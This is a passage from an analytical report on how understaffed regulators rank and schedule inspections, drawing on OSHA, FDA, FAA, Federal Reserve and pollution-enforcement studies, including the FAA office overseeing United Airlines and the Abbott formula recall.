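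Some of the best evidence on single inspections comes from workplace safety. California's safety agency randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), the study behind Levine's testimony, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones. The researchers used workers' compensation claims to count injuries, which avoided the problem with firms' own logs.

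Injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost fell by 26 percent at the inspected workplaces compared with the others. The improvement appeared to last at least five years. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales.

The Department of Labor rated the causal evidence "moderate" because only the inspected firms were selected at random. The researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they chose a comparison group by matching firms on industry and region.

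The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also ran a lottery because it was short of staff. Each area office worked out how many workplaces it could visit from a list of those with high injury rates, then drew that number at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9 percent.

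Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the research, reached a more cautious conclusion in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. It relied on the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, which covered 13,251 workplaces. The estimate was 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years, a drop of about 4 percent. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least that large about 7 percent of the time.

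The lower figure covers a shorter period. It is also conservative because inspectors visited 24 percent of the unselected workplaces within the next three years, which made the two groups more alike. The average inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent $1,400 to $4,250 per serious injury prevented. That looks like good value on either estimate, although employers also had to pay for any repairs.

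It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Li and Singleton compared workplaces just above the injury-rate cutoff for OSHA's priority list with workplaces just below it. They estimated that an inspection cut injuries serious enough to cause absence, restricted duties or a job transfer by about 20 percent in the following year, but found no effect in later years.

How often inspections should be required depends partly on how long their benefit lasts. If it lasts five years, inspecting every four years instead of every three may make little difference. If it lasts one year, the same change reduces the share of years with any benefit from 33 percent to 25 percent.

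### When extra inspections change little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a much less encouraging result from an experiment in Gujarat, India. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which increased inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories, aiming to bring them up to the prescribed minimum number of visits. This is close to what a manager would do to clear a backlog, so the experiment is a useful test of what clearing one achieves.

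In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues found that these factories were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But they complied only slightly more often. The regulator was also no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the legal limit.

The researchers attribute this to the extra visits going to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on suspected offenders. Half of the factories received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits, which were assigned at random, mostly went to factories that the regulator had some reason to neglect.

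Penalties mattered as well. Duflo and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the costs of regulation fell largely on extreme polluters, so a moderate polluter was more likely to get caught than before but faced little cost if it was.

In a simulation by Duflo and colleagues, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Because this result is simulated, it is less certain than the experimental results. The researchers also concluded that the regulator had poor information about which factories were polluting, so even the inspections it chose reduced pollution less than they could have.

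The American results can be reconciled with this. OSHA chose randomly among workplaces with high injury rates, and California chose randomly among workplaces in dangerous industries, so even random inspections went to places with plenty to fix. Putting a guard on a machine may also cost less than running pollution equipment every day.

An understaffed office usually drops visits to the firms it considers safest. If its judgment is good, it loses less per dropped visit than the average benefit found in the American studies, but if its information is poor, it may unknowingly be skipping some of its worst firms.

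### What a skipped check costs

These studies support estimates for large groups of inspections, but not predictions about which workplaces would have the additional injuries. The two estimates suggest that if OSHA skipped 100 inspections like those in its lottery, there would be between 80 and 240 more serious injuries over the next four or five years.

The effect is too small to detect at any one workplace. If 2.4 fewer injuries is a 9 percent drop, the average workplace would have about 27 serious injuries over five years without an inspection. If injuries happen independently, chance alone would often move that total up or down by five. A workplace that missed its inspection and then had 30 injuries might have had 30 even with the inspection.

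Blaming a particular accident on a skipped check requires evidence that the inspector would have looked at the part that failed, recognized the fault and got the firm to repair it in time. If each step had a 70 percent chance of success, the inspection would have had about a one-in-three chance of preventing the accident. The case for blaming the skipped check is stronger when it was a follow-up, because an inspector had already found the fault and only the repair was in doubt.

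The harm probably grows as the lapse gets longer. In the Dallas district, risky investments kept building up for two years. Kandrac and Schlusche also cite research by Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu, who found fewer loan losses at banks with more frequent examinations. Estimates based on Federal Reserve supervisory hours are consistent with this. One visit a few months late is therefore likely to matter much less than repeated missed visits at the same firm.

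None of these studies covers food plants or airlines, and airlines would be especially hard to study this way. The FAA plans its assessments according to risk, so researchers have no random selection to rely on. There are also few large airlines, and fatal crashes are so rare that researchers could not detect a 9 percent change in them. They would have to measure something more common, such as maintenance faults. But inspectors find some of those faults themselves, so airlines that are inspected more could again appear to have more problems.

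The inspector general's reports on SkyWest and United describe weak oversight, but they can't show how many faults better oversight would have prevented. An FAA office that can't complete all its lower-risk assessments could learn more about this by choosing at random which ones to do, then comparing the equipment problems airlines report in the areas it assessed with those in the areas it skipped.

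## Ranking firms for inspection

An office that can't inspect every firm has to decide which to inspect first. Ranking firms by risk alone can waste staff time. If a visit to the riskiest firm takes five weeks and corrects little, inspectors might prevent more harm by spending those weeks at several less dangerous firms.

### Harm prevented per hour

A better rule is to estimate how much harm each inspection would prevent and divide it by the staff hours the inspection would take. The result is the firm's *risk score*:

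risk score = chance of a serious fault × harm the fault would cause × share of that harm an inspection would prevent ÷ hours

Managers can measure harm in dollars, injuries or points, as long as they use the same unit for every firm. Here are the scores for three invented firms:

| Firm | Chance of a serious fault | Harm | Share prevented | Hours | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 | 50% | 100 | 0.05 |
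| B | 2% | 1,000 | 30% | 200 | 0.03 |
| C | 5% | 20 | 50% | 10 | 0.05 |
| B, after years without a visit | 4% | 1,000 | 30% | 200 | 0.06 |

At first, A and C tie and B comes last. A fault at B would do by far the most damage, but it is unlikely, an inspection would prevent less than a third of the harm, and the visit takes 200 hours.

Ranking by risk alone would give a different order. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) describes the conventional measure of risk as the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. By that measure, B comes first with 20, followed by A with 10 and C with 1. But an office that spent 200 hours on B could expect to prevent only 6 units of harm, while the same hours would cover A and ten firms like C and prevent 10.

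Scores need to change over time. A fault that begins after a visit may last until the next one, so the chance that a firm has a serious fault grows between inspections. If a firm like B has a 1 percent chance of developing one each year, the chance that it has one is about 2 percent two years after a clean inspection and 4 percent after four years. Resetting B's chance to 4 percent doubles its score to 0.06 and moves it to the top of the list.

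If the other scores stayed the same, B would overtake A and C about three years and four months after its last visit. Managers can therefore use the ranking to estimate an interval between visits for each firm and compare it with the required one. If the law requires an earlier visit, the office must make it, whatever the score.

All these numbers are estimates, and the harm from rare events is especially hard to estimate. If a fault at B would cause 2,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, B would score 0.06 without any reset. Managers should treat firms with similar scores as tied, and record their estimates so they can correct them after each inspection.

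### Dividing hours among banks

The economists behind the Liberty Street Economics post have worked out a fuller version of this rule for bank supervision. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, which the *Journal of Finance* published the following year, modeled how Federal Reserve supervisors divide a fixed number of hours among banks. In their model, the chance that a bank will be in distress next year is

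P = Φ((ρ − γs) ÷ σ)

Here ρ is the bank's own riskiness, s is the intensity of supervision, γ is how much supervision helps, and σ is the size of unpredictable shocks. The cumulative normal distribution function, Φ, turns the result into a probability.

The hours needed, H, depend on the intensity of supervision and on the bank's assets, A:

H = eˢ × A^α

The number α determines how quickly the hours grow with a bank's size. Eisenbach and his co-authors estimated it at about 0.6, so supervising a bank twice as large with the same intensity takes only about 50 percent more hours. In the formula, each doubling of hours adds the same amount to s, so an extra hour adds less at a bank that already receives many.

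Supervisors attach a weight, W, to distress at each bank, and divide their hours to make the total of W × P as small as possible. When they have done this, the following is true at every bank:

W × fall in P from one more hour = Λ

If an hour would do more good at another bank, supervisors can move it there, and they stop when no move would help. Economists call the good that one more hour would do the *shadow cost* of an hour, written Λ.

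This is close to the rule for firms A, B and C. The weight W represents harm, and the fall in P combines the chance of a fault with the share that an inspection would prevent. The main difference is that supervisors can give a bank a few more or fewer hours, while an office usually either inspects a firm or doesn't. An office that ranks its inspections can still estimate its own shadow cost, which is roughly the score of the first firm it doesn't reach, and could use that figure in a budget request.

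### How well supervisors followed the rule

Eisenbach and his co-authors applied the model to about 770 bank holding companies between 1998 and 2014. A simple comparison showed almost no benefit from extra hours because supervisors spend more time at banks they already worry about. The researchers therefore relied on differences in hours that were unrelated to a bank's own condition. For example, a bank received less attention when other banks in its district needed more. Small, healthy banks also tended to receive fewer hours in the year after an examination.

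With this method, doubling the hours spent on a bank reduced its chance of severe stress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. Severe stress means failing or receiving one of the two worst ratings. The benefit was close to zero for banks with the best rating and about 8 points for banks rated 3 or worse, which is a good reason to rank banks instead of treating them equally.

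The estimate for outright failure is harder to accept. It implies that doubling hours would cut the chance of failure by about 1 percentage point, but only 0.5 percent of banks failed in an average year. Since supervision can't prevent more failures than would have happened, the estimate can hold only for small changes in hours. The researchers did apply it to a small change, calculating that 1 percent more supervision would cost the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators about $47 million and save about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. The benefit would exceed the cost even if the true effect were only a quarter as large.

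Supervisors spent about 270 percent more hours on a risky bank, rated 3, than on a safe bank of the same size, rated 1. This is far above the 66 percent in the economists' 2016 post, but the model implies that the response should have been stronger still. If supervisors had given distress at safe and risky banks equal weight, the average chance of severe stress would have been 0.17 percentage points lower, whereas ignoring ratings would have made it 0.39 points higher. By this measure, actual practice was about 30 percent of the way from a full response to none.

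One possible reason is that people often give too much weight to very small chances of disaster. Supervisors may also have underestimated how likely the weakest banks were to fail. Either way, an office that relies on judgment can compare the order in which its inspectors visit firms with the ranking by score, and ask the inspectors to explain any differences.

When regulators rank banks, the weight they give each one matters as much as their estimate of its risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half and shifted its attention toward large banks. Supervisory hours, adjusted for bank size and rating, rose by about 90 percent at banks with more than $10 billion in assets and fell by more than 20 percent at smaller ones. Eisenbach and colleagues found that this shift raised average risk across all banks, because risk rose more at small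 banks than it fell at large ones.

The shift may still have been justified. The rise was much smaller when the researchers weighted banks by their assets, and the failure of a very large bank can damage the whole economy. If that damage grows faster than the bank's assets, accepting more failures among small banks may be worthwhile. The ranking can't show whether it is, so whoever sets the harm figures should be able to defend them.

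The Federal Reserve also used its supervisors' hours less effectively by ranking banks separately in each of its twelve districts. The largest banks in a district received 86 percent more hours than similar banks that were not among the largest in theirs. Some districts were persistently shorter of staff than others. According to the model, moving hours from well-staffed districts to short-staffed ones would have reduced average distress, though by much less than hiring more supervisors earlier. Any agency with regional offices could check for the same problem by comparing the score at which each office runs out of hours.

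### Risk classes at the FDA and risk plans at the FAA

The FDA's two main classes of domestic food plant rank risk much less finely than a score would. They reflect how likely a fault is and how much harm it would cause, but not how many hours an inspection needs or how much harm the inspection would prevent.

Inspecting a high-risk plant costs, on average, about 1.9 times as much as inspecting any other plant, so it must prevent about 1.9 times as much harm to be equally good value. If the FDA met both required intervals, it would spend slightly more than half of its inspection money on lower-risk plants. That may be sensible, but the risk classes alone aren't enough to tell, because plants just below the high-risk line have the same five-year interval as plants that pose almost no danger.

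Classes let anyone check whether the agency met its deadlines. But they can also hide a staff shortage because, as Black and Baldwin observe, regulators tend to label only as many risks "high" as they have the resources to manage. Where high-risk firms pay higher fees, an agency that needs the money has a reason to classify more firms as high-risk. To judge whether the classes reflect danger, a manager can look at how the number of high-risk firms changed when staffing or fees changed.

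The FAA's plan for a large airline ranks parts of the airline's operation, such as maintenance or dispatch, instead of ranking companies. The same formula would work here, with each assessment in place of a firm.

This system can respond to a new problem without waiting years for a deadline, but its results depend on the information it uses. If inspectors miss that a violation is a repeat, as they sometimes did at SkyWest, they will underestimate the chance of another one. Voluntary disclosures can have the opposite effect, making an airline that reports its mistakes look riskier than one that hides them. Because each office plans for its own airline, one office may be checking minor matters while another can't get to serious ones, much as in the Federal Reserve's districts.

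### Predicting where an inspection will help

OSHA's workplace inspection lottery shows how much a better ranking can achieve. Each year, the agency surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Area offices worked through the primary list before starting the secondary one.

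Johnson and colleagues used the results to test two other ways of choosing workplaces to inspect, each based on a statistical model. One model predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. The other estimated how many injuries an inspection would prevent. The researchers built the models with half of the workplaces in the lottery and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 250 different splits.

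With the same number of inspections, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), an article by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review, estimates the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade, worth almost $1 billion.

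The second-best method, predicting injuries, is more useful for most offices because it requires only good records. Estimating how many injuries an inspection would prevent at each firm requires something like OSHA's lottery, with thousands of inspected and uninspected workplaces to compare. The prediction models were fairly accurate, explaining about 70 percent of the variation in later injuries among workplaces that OSHA had not selected.

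The results are estimates of what OSHA could have done, and no area office has tried the new rankings as part of this research. The benefit of an average OSHA inspection is also uncertain, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the total of 16,000.

Another drawback of complex models, which the three researchers acknowledge, is that firms and even inspectors may not understand why a "black box" selected a particular workplace. A formula with four estimates is less precise, but a manager can explain every part of it and an auditor can check it.

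### Old data and firms that learn the rule

Rankings often rely on old records. OSHA's lists used injury rates from two years earlier, and a factory can replace its machines or managers in that time. The Regulatory Review article points out that a poor record under OSHA's method does not guarantee that a workplace is dangerous today. A clean record can be just as misleading if nobody has visited recently, or if the last check was remote and missed problems an inspector would have seen in person.

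The best reply is to use old records to predict present conditions instead of ranking firms directly by their past. This works without hindsight. When Johnson and colleagues built their models from only the 2001–2006 lists and applied them to the 2007–2010 lists, the gains were similar to those from models that used the whole decade. An office without a statistician can do a simple version by raising a firm's estimated chance of a fault for each year since its last visit, as with firm B.

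Firms may also learn how the office chooses and adjust their behavior. A factory that knows the cutoff for OSHA's list might report fewer injuries to stay below it. Johnson and colleagues found no unusual clustering of workplaces just below the cutoffs. Managers had little chance of aiming for the right number because the cutoffs usually changed from year to year and applied to injuries from two years before, though the age of the data also made the ranking less accurate. OSHA also audited a random sample of the injury reports and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones.

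The same researchers tested whether the threat of inspection alone improved safety. Workplaces just above a cutoff were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than those just below it. Among workplaces that inspectors did not visit, however, those above the primary cutoff had no fewer injuries the next year than those below it, probably because OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived.

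Firms can learn quickly when inspections follow a pattern. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomized trial in Chile in which officials audited vendors who sold fish illegally, while mystery shoppers checked on the vendors every day. Audits worked less well when they followed a predictable schedule and, more surprisingly, when they were very frequent. Vendors found ways to avoid fines, and more audits gave them more opportunities to learn how.

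A regulator can publish the factors it uses to rank firms, which helps them improve. Keeping the inspection dates and cutoffs secret makes it harder for them to prepare just for the visit. With warning, a food plant can clean up for a week and a bank can tidy its files. Fish vendors can hide their stock within minutes, though an airline can't hide a badly maintained plane that quickly.

### The many low-risk firms

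A ranking can leave most firms at the bottom of the list for years. Black and Baldwin, who studied this problem with four environmental regulators in the United Kingdom and Ireland, argue that an agency can't ignore them. Conditions at a firm may change without anyone noticing. The public may also care about matters the agency considers minor, such as noise and smells, and politicians may not accept a low score as an excuse after an accident.

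Two firms with the same low risk score may need different treatment. A dry cleaner that rarely changes its methods and couldn't do much damage even if badly run needs little attention. A site that stores dangerous chemicals may have a low score only because its manager is excellent. If that manager leaves, the danger could rise long before the next inspection. Black and Baldwin therefore suggest asking whether a low score depends on good management, and whether the risk could change or build up before the next review. If either is true, the firm could report changes of management or equipment, which would prompt the office to recalculate its score.

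Small risks can also add up to serious damage, as when thousands of farms each wash a little waste into the same river. Ranking farms one at a time would miss this because no single farm looks important. Suppose each farm has a 1 percent chance of a fault that causes 5 units of harm, and a ten-hour visit would prevent half of the expected harm. Each farm's score is only 0.0025, so inspectors would never visit.

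But they could test the stream below 50 farms and visit a farm only if the water is polluted. If the test and any visits take 20 hours on average and still prevent half of the harm, the score is 0.0625, which is higher than any firm's score in the earlier example. The low score for each farm was a sign that visiting farms individually was the wrong method.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive reached a similar conclusion about workplaces, which it inspected once every 14.5 years on average. Ranking by risk left it with a huge number of firms that looked much the same. Black and Baldwin report that it began grouping small and medium-sized businesses and asking what, other than inspection, would best influence each group.

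Some evidence also suggests that offices can safely leave longer gaps between inspections. Black and Baldwin cite research in which less frequent inspections had little or no effect on how quickly firms' compliance declined. This supports visiting low-risk firms less often, but not ending visits altogether. Regulators in the survey said changes in risk were hard to spot, and they often learned of them only from complaints.

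### Why some inspections should be random

An office that visits only high-scoring firms can't discover that its scores are wrong. It will keep finding faults at those firms, which seems to confirm the ranking, while faults elsewhere go unrecorded. If it then uses its inspection records to update the scores, firms it never visits will continue to look safe.

Random inspections break this cycle. Suppose an office believes that 2 percent of its low-scoring firms have serious faults, then inspects 50 of them at random and finds serious faults at five. If the true figure were 2 percent, the chance of finding five or more would be about one in 300, so the office should raise its estimate for the whole group. Finding no faults in 50 visits would be less conclusive, because that result is still plausible if as many as 6 percent of the firms have them.

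The draw also gives every firm some chance of a visit, so a firm with a low score can't assume it is safe to break the rules. Choosing firms at random takes almost no staff time, as Black and Baldwin point out, and a firm that is chosen can't complain of unfair treatment. They add that publicity can make random inspections an effective deterrent, which fits with the lack of any response to OSHA's unannounced list.

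Random visits use hours that could have gone to firms with higher scores. If a random visit prevented a third as much harm as a chosen one, as in the simulation by Duflo and colleagues, an office that made one visit in ten at random would prevent about 7 percent less harm than if it chose every visit. That loss seems reasonable if it lets the office find out whether the ranking works, though an office with only a few inspections a year would need to combine several years of random visits to learn much from them.

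Managers need to select firms for random inspection by computer or lottery, and inspectors need to visit every firm selected. If inspectors skip the distant or difficult firms, the sample is no longer random. Managers should also record these inspections separately, because mixing them with visits to firms with high risk scores would make the average firm look worse than it is.

### Watching past offenders more closely

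A small office can also get more from its inspections by basing how often it returns to each firm on that firm's behavior. The economist Winston Harrington set out the theory in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain why many firms obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small.

In Harrington's scheme, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It rarely inspects the main group, but a firm caught breaking the rules moves to a watch group, where inspections are more frequent and penalties are higher. A firm can return to the main group by passing inspections, which gives it a reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine.

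For example, suppose compliance costs a plant $40,000 a year and the largest possible fine is $60,000. The inspection office has enough staff to inspect 37.5 percent of plants each year, and its inspectors always notice a violation. If the office picks plants at random, the expected fine for a plant that breaks the rules is at most $22,500 a year. Breaking the rules is cheaper than complying, so a plant that only considers money never complies.

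Now the office creates a watch group. Plants in the main group have a 25 percent chance of inspection each year, and a violation moves them to the watch group without a fine. Plants in the watch group have a 50 percent chance of inspection, pay the full $60,000 fine for a violation, and need two clean inspections to leave.

A plant that keeps breaking the rules in the watch group can expect fines of $30,000 a year. If it complies instead, it will spend an average of four years in the watch group and then four in the main group, where it can save money by breaking the rules again. Over this cycle, its costs average $20,000 a year, so complying while under watch is cheaper. At any time, about half of the plants are in the watch group and complying. The office has raised compliance from zero to 50 percent with the same number of inspections as before and no larger fines.

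The other half of the plants are still breaking the rules, so this scheme is better suited to faults that do modest damage than to faults that could kill people. It also assumes that managers plan several years ahead and know what they are doing wrong.

The scheme also depends on the office keeping up its visits to the watch group. If a staff shortage cuts the chance of inspection there from 50 percent to 25 percent, the expected fine falls to $15,000 a year. Earning two clean inspections then takes eight years on average, and a plant that complies during that time pays an average of about $26,700 a year over the full cycle. Breaking the rules becomes cheaper than complying in both groups, and compliance falls back to zero. An office that is losing staff should therefore protect its visits to known offenders and, if necessary, make the watch group smaller.

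## How urgent cases displace routine inspections

A ranking of routine inspections is only useful if inspectors have time to work through it. When accidents and complaints take up more of their time, inspectors tend to spend less of it on routine inspections, including ones that law or policy requires.

### The FAA office that oversees United Airlines

The FAA office responsible for United Airlines oversees the airline's flight and maintenance operations in the United States and abroad (FAA, *United Airlines CMO*). The Transportation Department's inspector general completed an audit of the office on February 18, 2026. Two weeks later, the deputy inspector general told a House subcommittee that 33 percent of the office's inspector positions were vacant and that the vacancies were hindering oversight (Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*).

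The shortage changed what inspectors did first. They turned to investigations, accidents and incidents, then to surveillance, and to certification only "if time permits", according to the audit passage quoted in Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon 'Virtual' Inspections* (2026). Surveillance is the FAA's word for its continuing checks on an airline, most of which are routine inspections.

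Surveillance ranks second, so it gets whatever hours investigations leave. The ranking depends on the type of work, not on how much harm an hour of it would prevent. An inspector who followed it strictly would look into a minor incident before visiting a risky repair shop that was a year overdue for inspection.

Missed inspections are easiest to count at repair shops. United uses 22 outside companies, in the United States and abroad, for essential maintenance, and the FAA office has to inspect them. The office failed to complete 8 of the 22 required inspections (36 percent) in fiscal 2023 and 13 of 22 (59 percent) in fiscal 2024, according to AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices*.

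These totals don't show how many companies went without a completed inspection in both years. It could be anywhere from none to all eight of those missed in 2023. This matters because a second missed visit to the same company is probably more dangerous than a first.

The auditors blamed the missed inspections on unfilled positions. Urgent work may well have contributed, since United had a run of incidents in fiscal 2024, including a wheel that fell off a plane and a panel that came off a Boeing 737 in flight. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported on a note telling United employees to expect more of an FAA presence for several weeks and a pause in certification work. But the office had already missed more than a third of these inspections the year before. Bloomberg Government reported that the auditors also found the office's travel budget insufficient, which would make overseas repair shops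 especially hard to reach. Nobody has published figures on how much each cause contributed.

### Four inspectors for 521 planes

The shortage is worst where urgent work is most common. Shepardson, who covered the audit for Reuters, reports that four FAA staff oversee United's 521 Boeing 737s, more than half of its fleet, while three oversee its 53 Boeing 767s. That is about 130 planes per person for the 737s and 18 for the 767s. Managers at the office told the auditors that the 737s also have the most unplanned events.

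The four positions met the FAA's own staffing rules, but the auditors concluded that four were too few to carry out all the required surveillance. To keep up, the office borrowed inspectors from other fleets. Borrowing makes sense if those inspectors have time to spare. Otherwise, an incident on a 737 can delay a routine inspection of a 767, and the records for the 737 won't show why.

Engine oversight is even more vulnerable to disruption. Two inspectors cover more than 2,000 engines, and one was due to retire in 2026, according to Broderick's *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues*. If one inspector spends a month investigating an engine failure, the office loses half of its routine engine oversight for that month.

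FAA policy allows an office to postpone an inspection and record that resources were not available. Managers at the United office often told inspectors to do the work remotely instead, so the records understated the shortage. The audit's six recommendations include a policy on when to postpone an inspection and staffing rules that account for fleet size. The FAA agreed fully or partly with all six and set a deadline of December 31, 2026.

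### How the backlog grows

A hypothetical office of 12 inspectors has 15,000 usable hours a year. It normally spends 6,000 on urgent cases and 9,000 on routine inspections. Each routine inspection takes 60 hours, so the office can do 150 a year, exactly enough to visit each of its 450 firms once every three years.

Then urgent work rises to 9,000 hours and stays there. Only 6,000 hours remain for routine work, enough for 100 inspections.

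| Year | Newly due | Carried over | Completed | Left undone | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 60% |
| 4 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 60% |

A third of the routine work goes undone in the first year and half goes undone in the second, even though the inspectors are equally productive in both years. Managers who report only the number of completed inspections would report 100 every year, so their figures would show no decline after the first year.

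The backlog stops growing in the fourth year only because fewer firms come due. The office inspected fewer firms three years earlier, and a firm that is already overdue can't come due again. From then on, the office visits each firm every four and a half years instead of every three.

An office with no spare hours can't clear the backlog from even a short surge until fewer inspections come due. If urgent work returned to normal after one year, the office would still have 50 overdue inspections for the next two years, because it would have only enough hours for those newly coming due. It would clear the backlog in the fourth year, when the number coming due fell to 100.

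This still assumes that missed inspections have no effect on urgent work. Suppose instead that each year one in ten overdue firms has a problem that an inspection would have prevented, and that each problem takes 150 hours to investigate. The 50 firms left over from the first year produce five extra cases in the second. Those cases take 750 hours, enough time for about 12 routine inspections, so the backlog grows faster and produces more cases the following year. By the fifth year the office completes only about 40 routine inspections, and by the tenth it does none.

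If one overdue firm in 25 has such a problem, the office settles at about 79 inspections a year instead of collapsing. Which of these is closer to the truth will differ by industry. The workplace studies suggest that inspections prevent some injuries, but they don't measure how many hours of later investigation an inspection saves. An office could start to find out by recording, for every urgent case, whether the firm was overdue for a routine visit when the problem arose. It would then have to compare overdue firms with similar firms that were up to date.

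### Why urgent work usually wins

Urgent work should often come first. A credible complaint makes it more likely that a firm has a serious fault, which raises its risk score. But managers may also favor urgent cases for reasons that have little to do with preventing harm.

The 3,000 hours that the hypothetical office moved to urgent work are enough for 20 investigations or 50 routine inspections. Suppose that one in 50 ignored complaints leads to a serious accident, that one in 100 skipped routine inspections does too, and that a visit would have prevented each of these accidents. The investigations would then prevent 0.4 accidents on average and the routine inspections 0.5, so the routine inspections are the better use of the time.

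The manager's own risk is very different. An ignored complaint is on file, so if an accident follows, reporters or legislators will probably find it. If an accident follows a skipped inspection, people may never connect the two, because nobody knows what the inspector would have found. Suppose they do so one time in ten. Spending the hours on complaints then prevents 0.4 accidents that would be blamed on the office, eight times the 0.05 prevented by spending them on routine inspections. A manager who wanted to avoid blame would choose the complaints, although that choice allows more accidents overall.

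The political scientist Michael Lipsky described how front-line officials cope with too much work in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). The teachers, police officers and welfare workers he wrote about have more clients than they can serve properly and considerable freedom in how they treat them. They ration their time by making people wait, handling cases in standard ways and favoring some clients over others. Lipsky argued that these habits become the policy the public experiences, whatever the law says. The order of work at the United office fits this description, since it arose as inspectors adapted to a shortage and it helped determine which required inspections took place.

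Lipsky also observed that demand for a public service tends to grow when the service improves. If an inspection office answers tips quickly, more people may send them. That is good for safety, but the additional tips may fill any hours added for urgent cases without relieving the pressure on routine work.

The problem is worse for inspection than in Lipsky's cases, because a family waiting for welfare payments will complain about the delay, while a food plant has little reason to complain that its inspector is late. Of the three kinds of work at the United office, routine inspection is the only one that nobody outside is waiting for. With certification, for example, an airline that wants to add aircraft or routes will press the FAA to approve them.

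The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom provided a more formal explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, an employee divides time between two tasks and finds an hour of either equally tiring. The employee receives a reward of b₁ for each hour on the first task and b₂ for each hour on the second. If b₁ is even slightly larger than b₂, the employee spends every hour on the first task. Both get attention only if

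b₁ = b₂

If the employer can measure only one of the tasks, it can't reward the other, so b₂ is zero. Any reward for the measured task then draws time away from the unmeasured one. If both tasks matter and people will do some work without a bonus, the employer may do best to set b₁ to zero as well and pay a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom used this result to help explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the job.

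Government inspectors are paid salaries, so their incentives are mostly praise, promotion and avoiding blame. An agency can't eliminate these incentives, because some of the praise and blame comes from newspapers, which it doesn't control. It can strengthen the incentive to do routine work by publishing how many required inspections it missed. But that rewards completing visits more than doing them well, and inspectors under pressure may make shorter visits.

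### A warning that went unread

Putting urgent work first doesn't help if nobody recognizes which reports are urgent. Abbott Laboratories' plant in Sturgis, Michigan, supplied about 16 percent of US infant formula before February 2022, when the company stopped production there and recalled several products. Parents and doctors had reported infants infected with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that rarely infects people but can kill young babies. The Office of Inspector General at the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), audited the FDA's handling of the case in *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024).

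In February 2021, a whistleblower's lawyer sent allegations about the plant to the Department of Labor, which forwarded them to the FDA's whistleblower inbox three days later. The duties of the FDA's national complaint coordinator included monitoring that inbox, but the post had been vacant for 13 months. The people covering it had other responsibilities, and one of them archived the email by mistake. FDA staff found the email more than 15 months later, after a press inquiry.

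In October 2021, the whistleblower's lawyer tried again, sending paper copies of the complaint to seven FDA officials and emailing some of them and their staff. District staff acknowledged the email on October 21, but the agency's most senior officials did not see the complaint until February 14, 2022. The FDA had no procedure for deciding which complaints should go to its leaders, and the paper copies probably got stuck in a short-staffed mailroom.

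District staff did plan a for-cause inspection, but it began 102 days after they received the complaint. The FDA did not contact Abbott to arrange the visit for the first 70 of those days. Abbott then reported a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant, and FDA managers postponed the inspection for another month. The agency had a policy on which inspections were too important to suspend during the pandemic, but the policy set no deadline for starting them. Investigators arrived on January 31, 2022, and found a preliminary sign of *Cronobacter* within a week. Abbott began its recall ten days later.

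The FDA received another warning on September 20, 2021, the first day of a routine inspection of the plant, in a complaint about an infant who had fallen ill after drinking Abbott's formula. The investigator had read the plant's complaint history before the visit. But the staff handling the new complaint did not know that an inspection was under way, and the team at the plant learned of the complaint only after the inspection had closed.

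The FDA normally inspected Abbott's formula plant every year, but it suspended routine inspections during the pandemic and skipped the one planned for September 2020. Abbott had found *Cronobacter* in finished formula in September 2019 and June 2020. It did not distribute those batches, so the law did not require it to tell the FDA, and investigators learned of both results only in September 2021. An inspection in 2020 might have revealed the results a year earlier.

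That might not have prevented the crisis. The plant kept operating for five months after the FDA did learn of the results. The FDA also has not shown that the formula caused any of the illnesses, since genetic tests did not match bacteria from the plant to samples from sick infants. The gap between visits was within the legal limit, because the law at the time required only one visit every three years. The FDA skipped the visit because of the pandemic, not a shortage of investigators. The audit does establish that the FDA was slow to act on warnings it already had.

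The FDA had generally inspected the plant once a year, but in the aftermath it inspected it six times between June and December 2022. The extra inspections may have delayed visits to other food plants and helped create a backlog.

### Three ways to protect routine work

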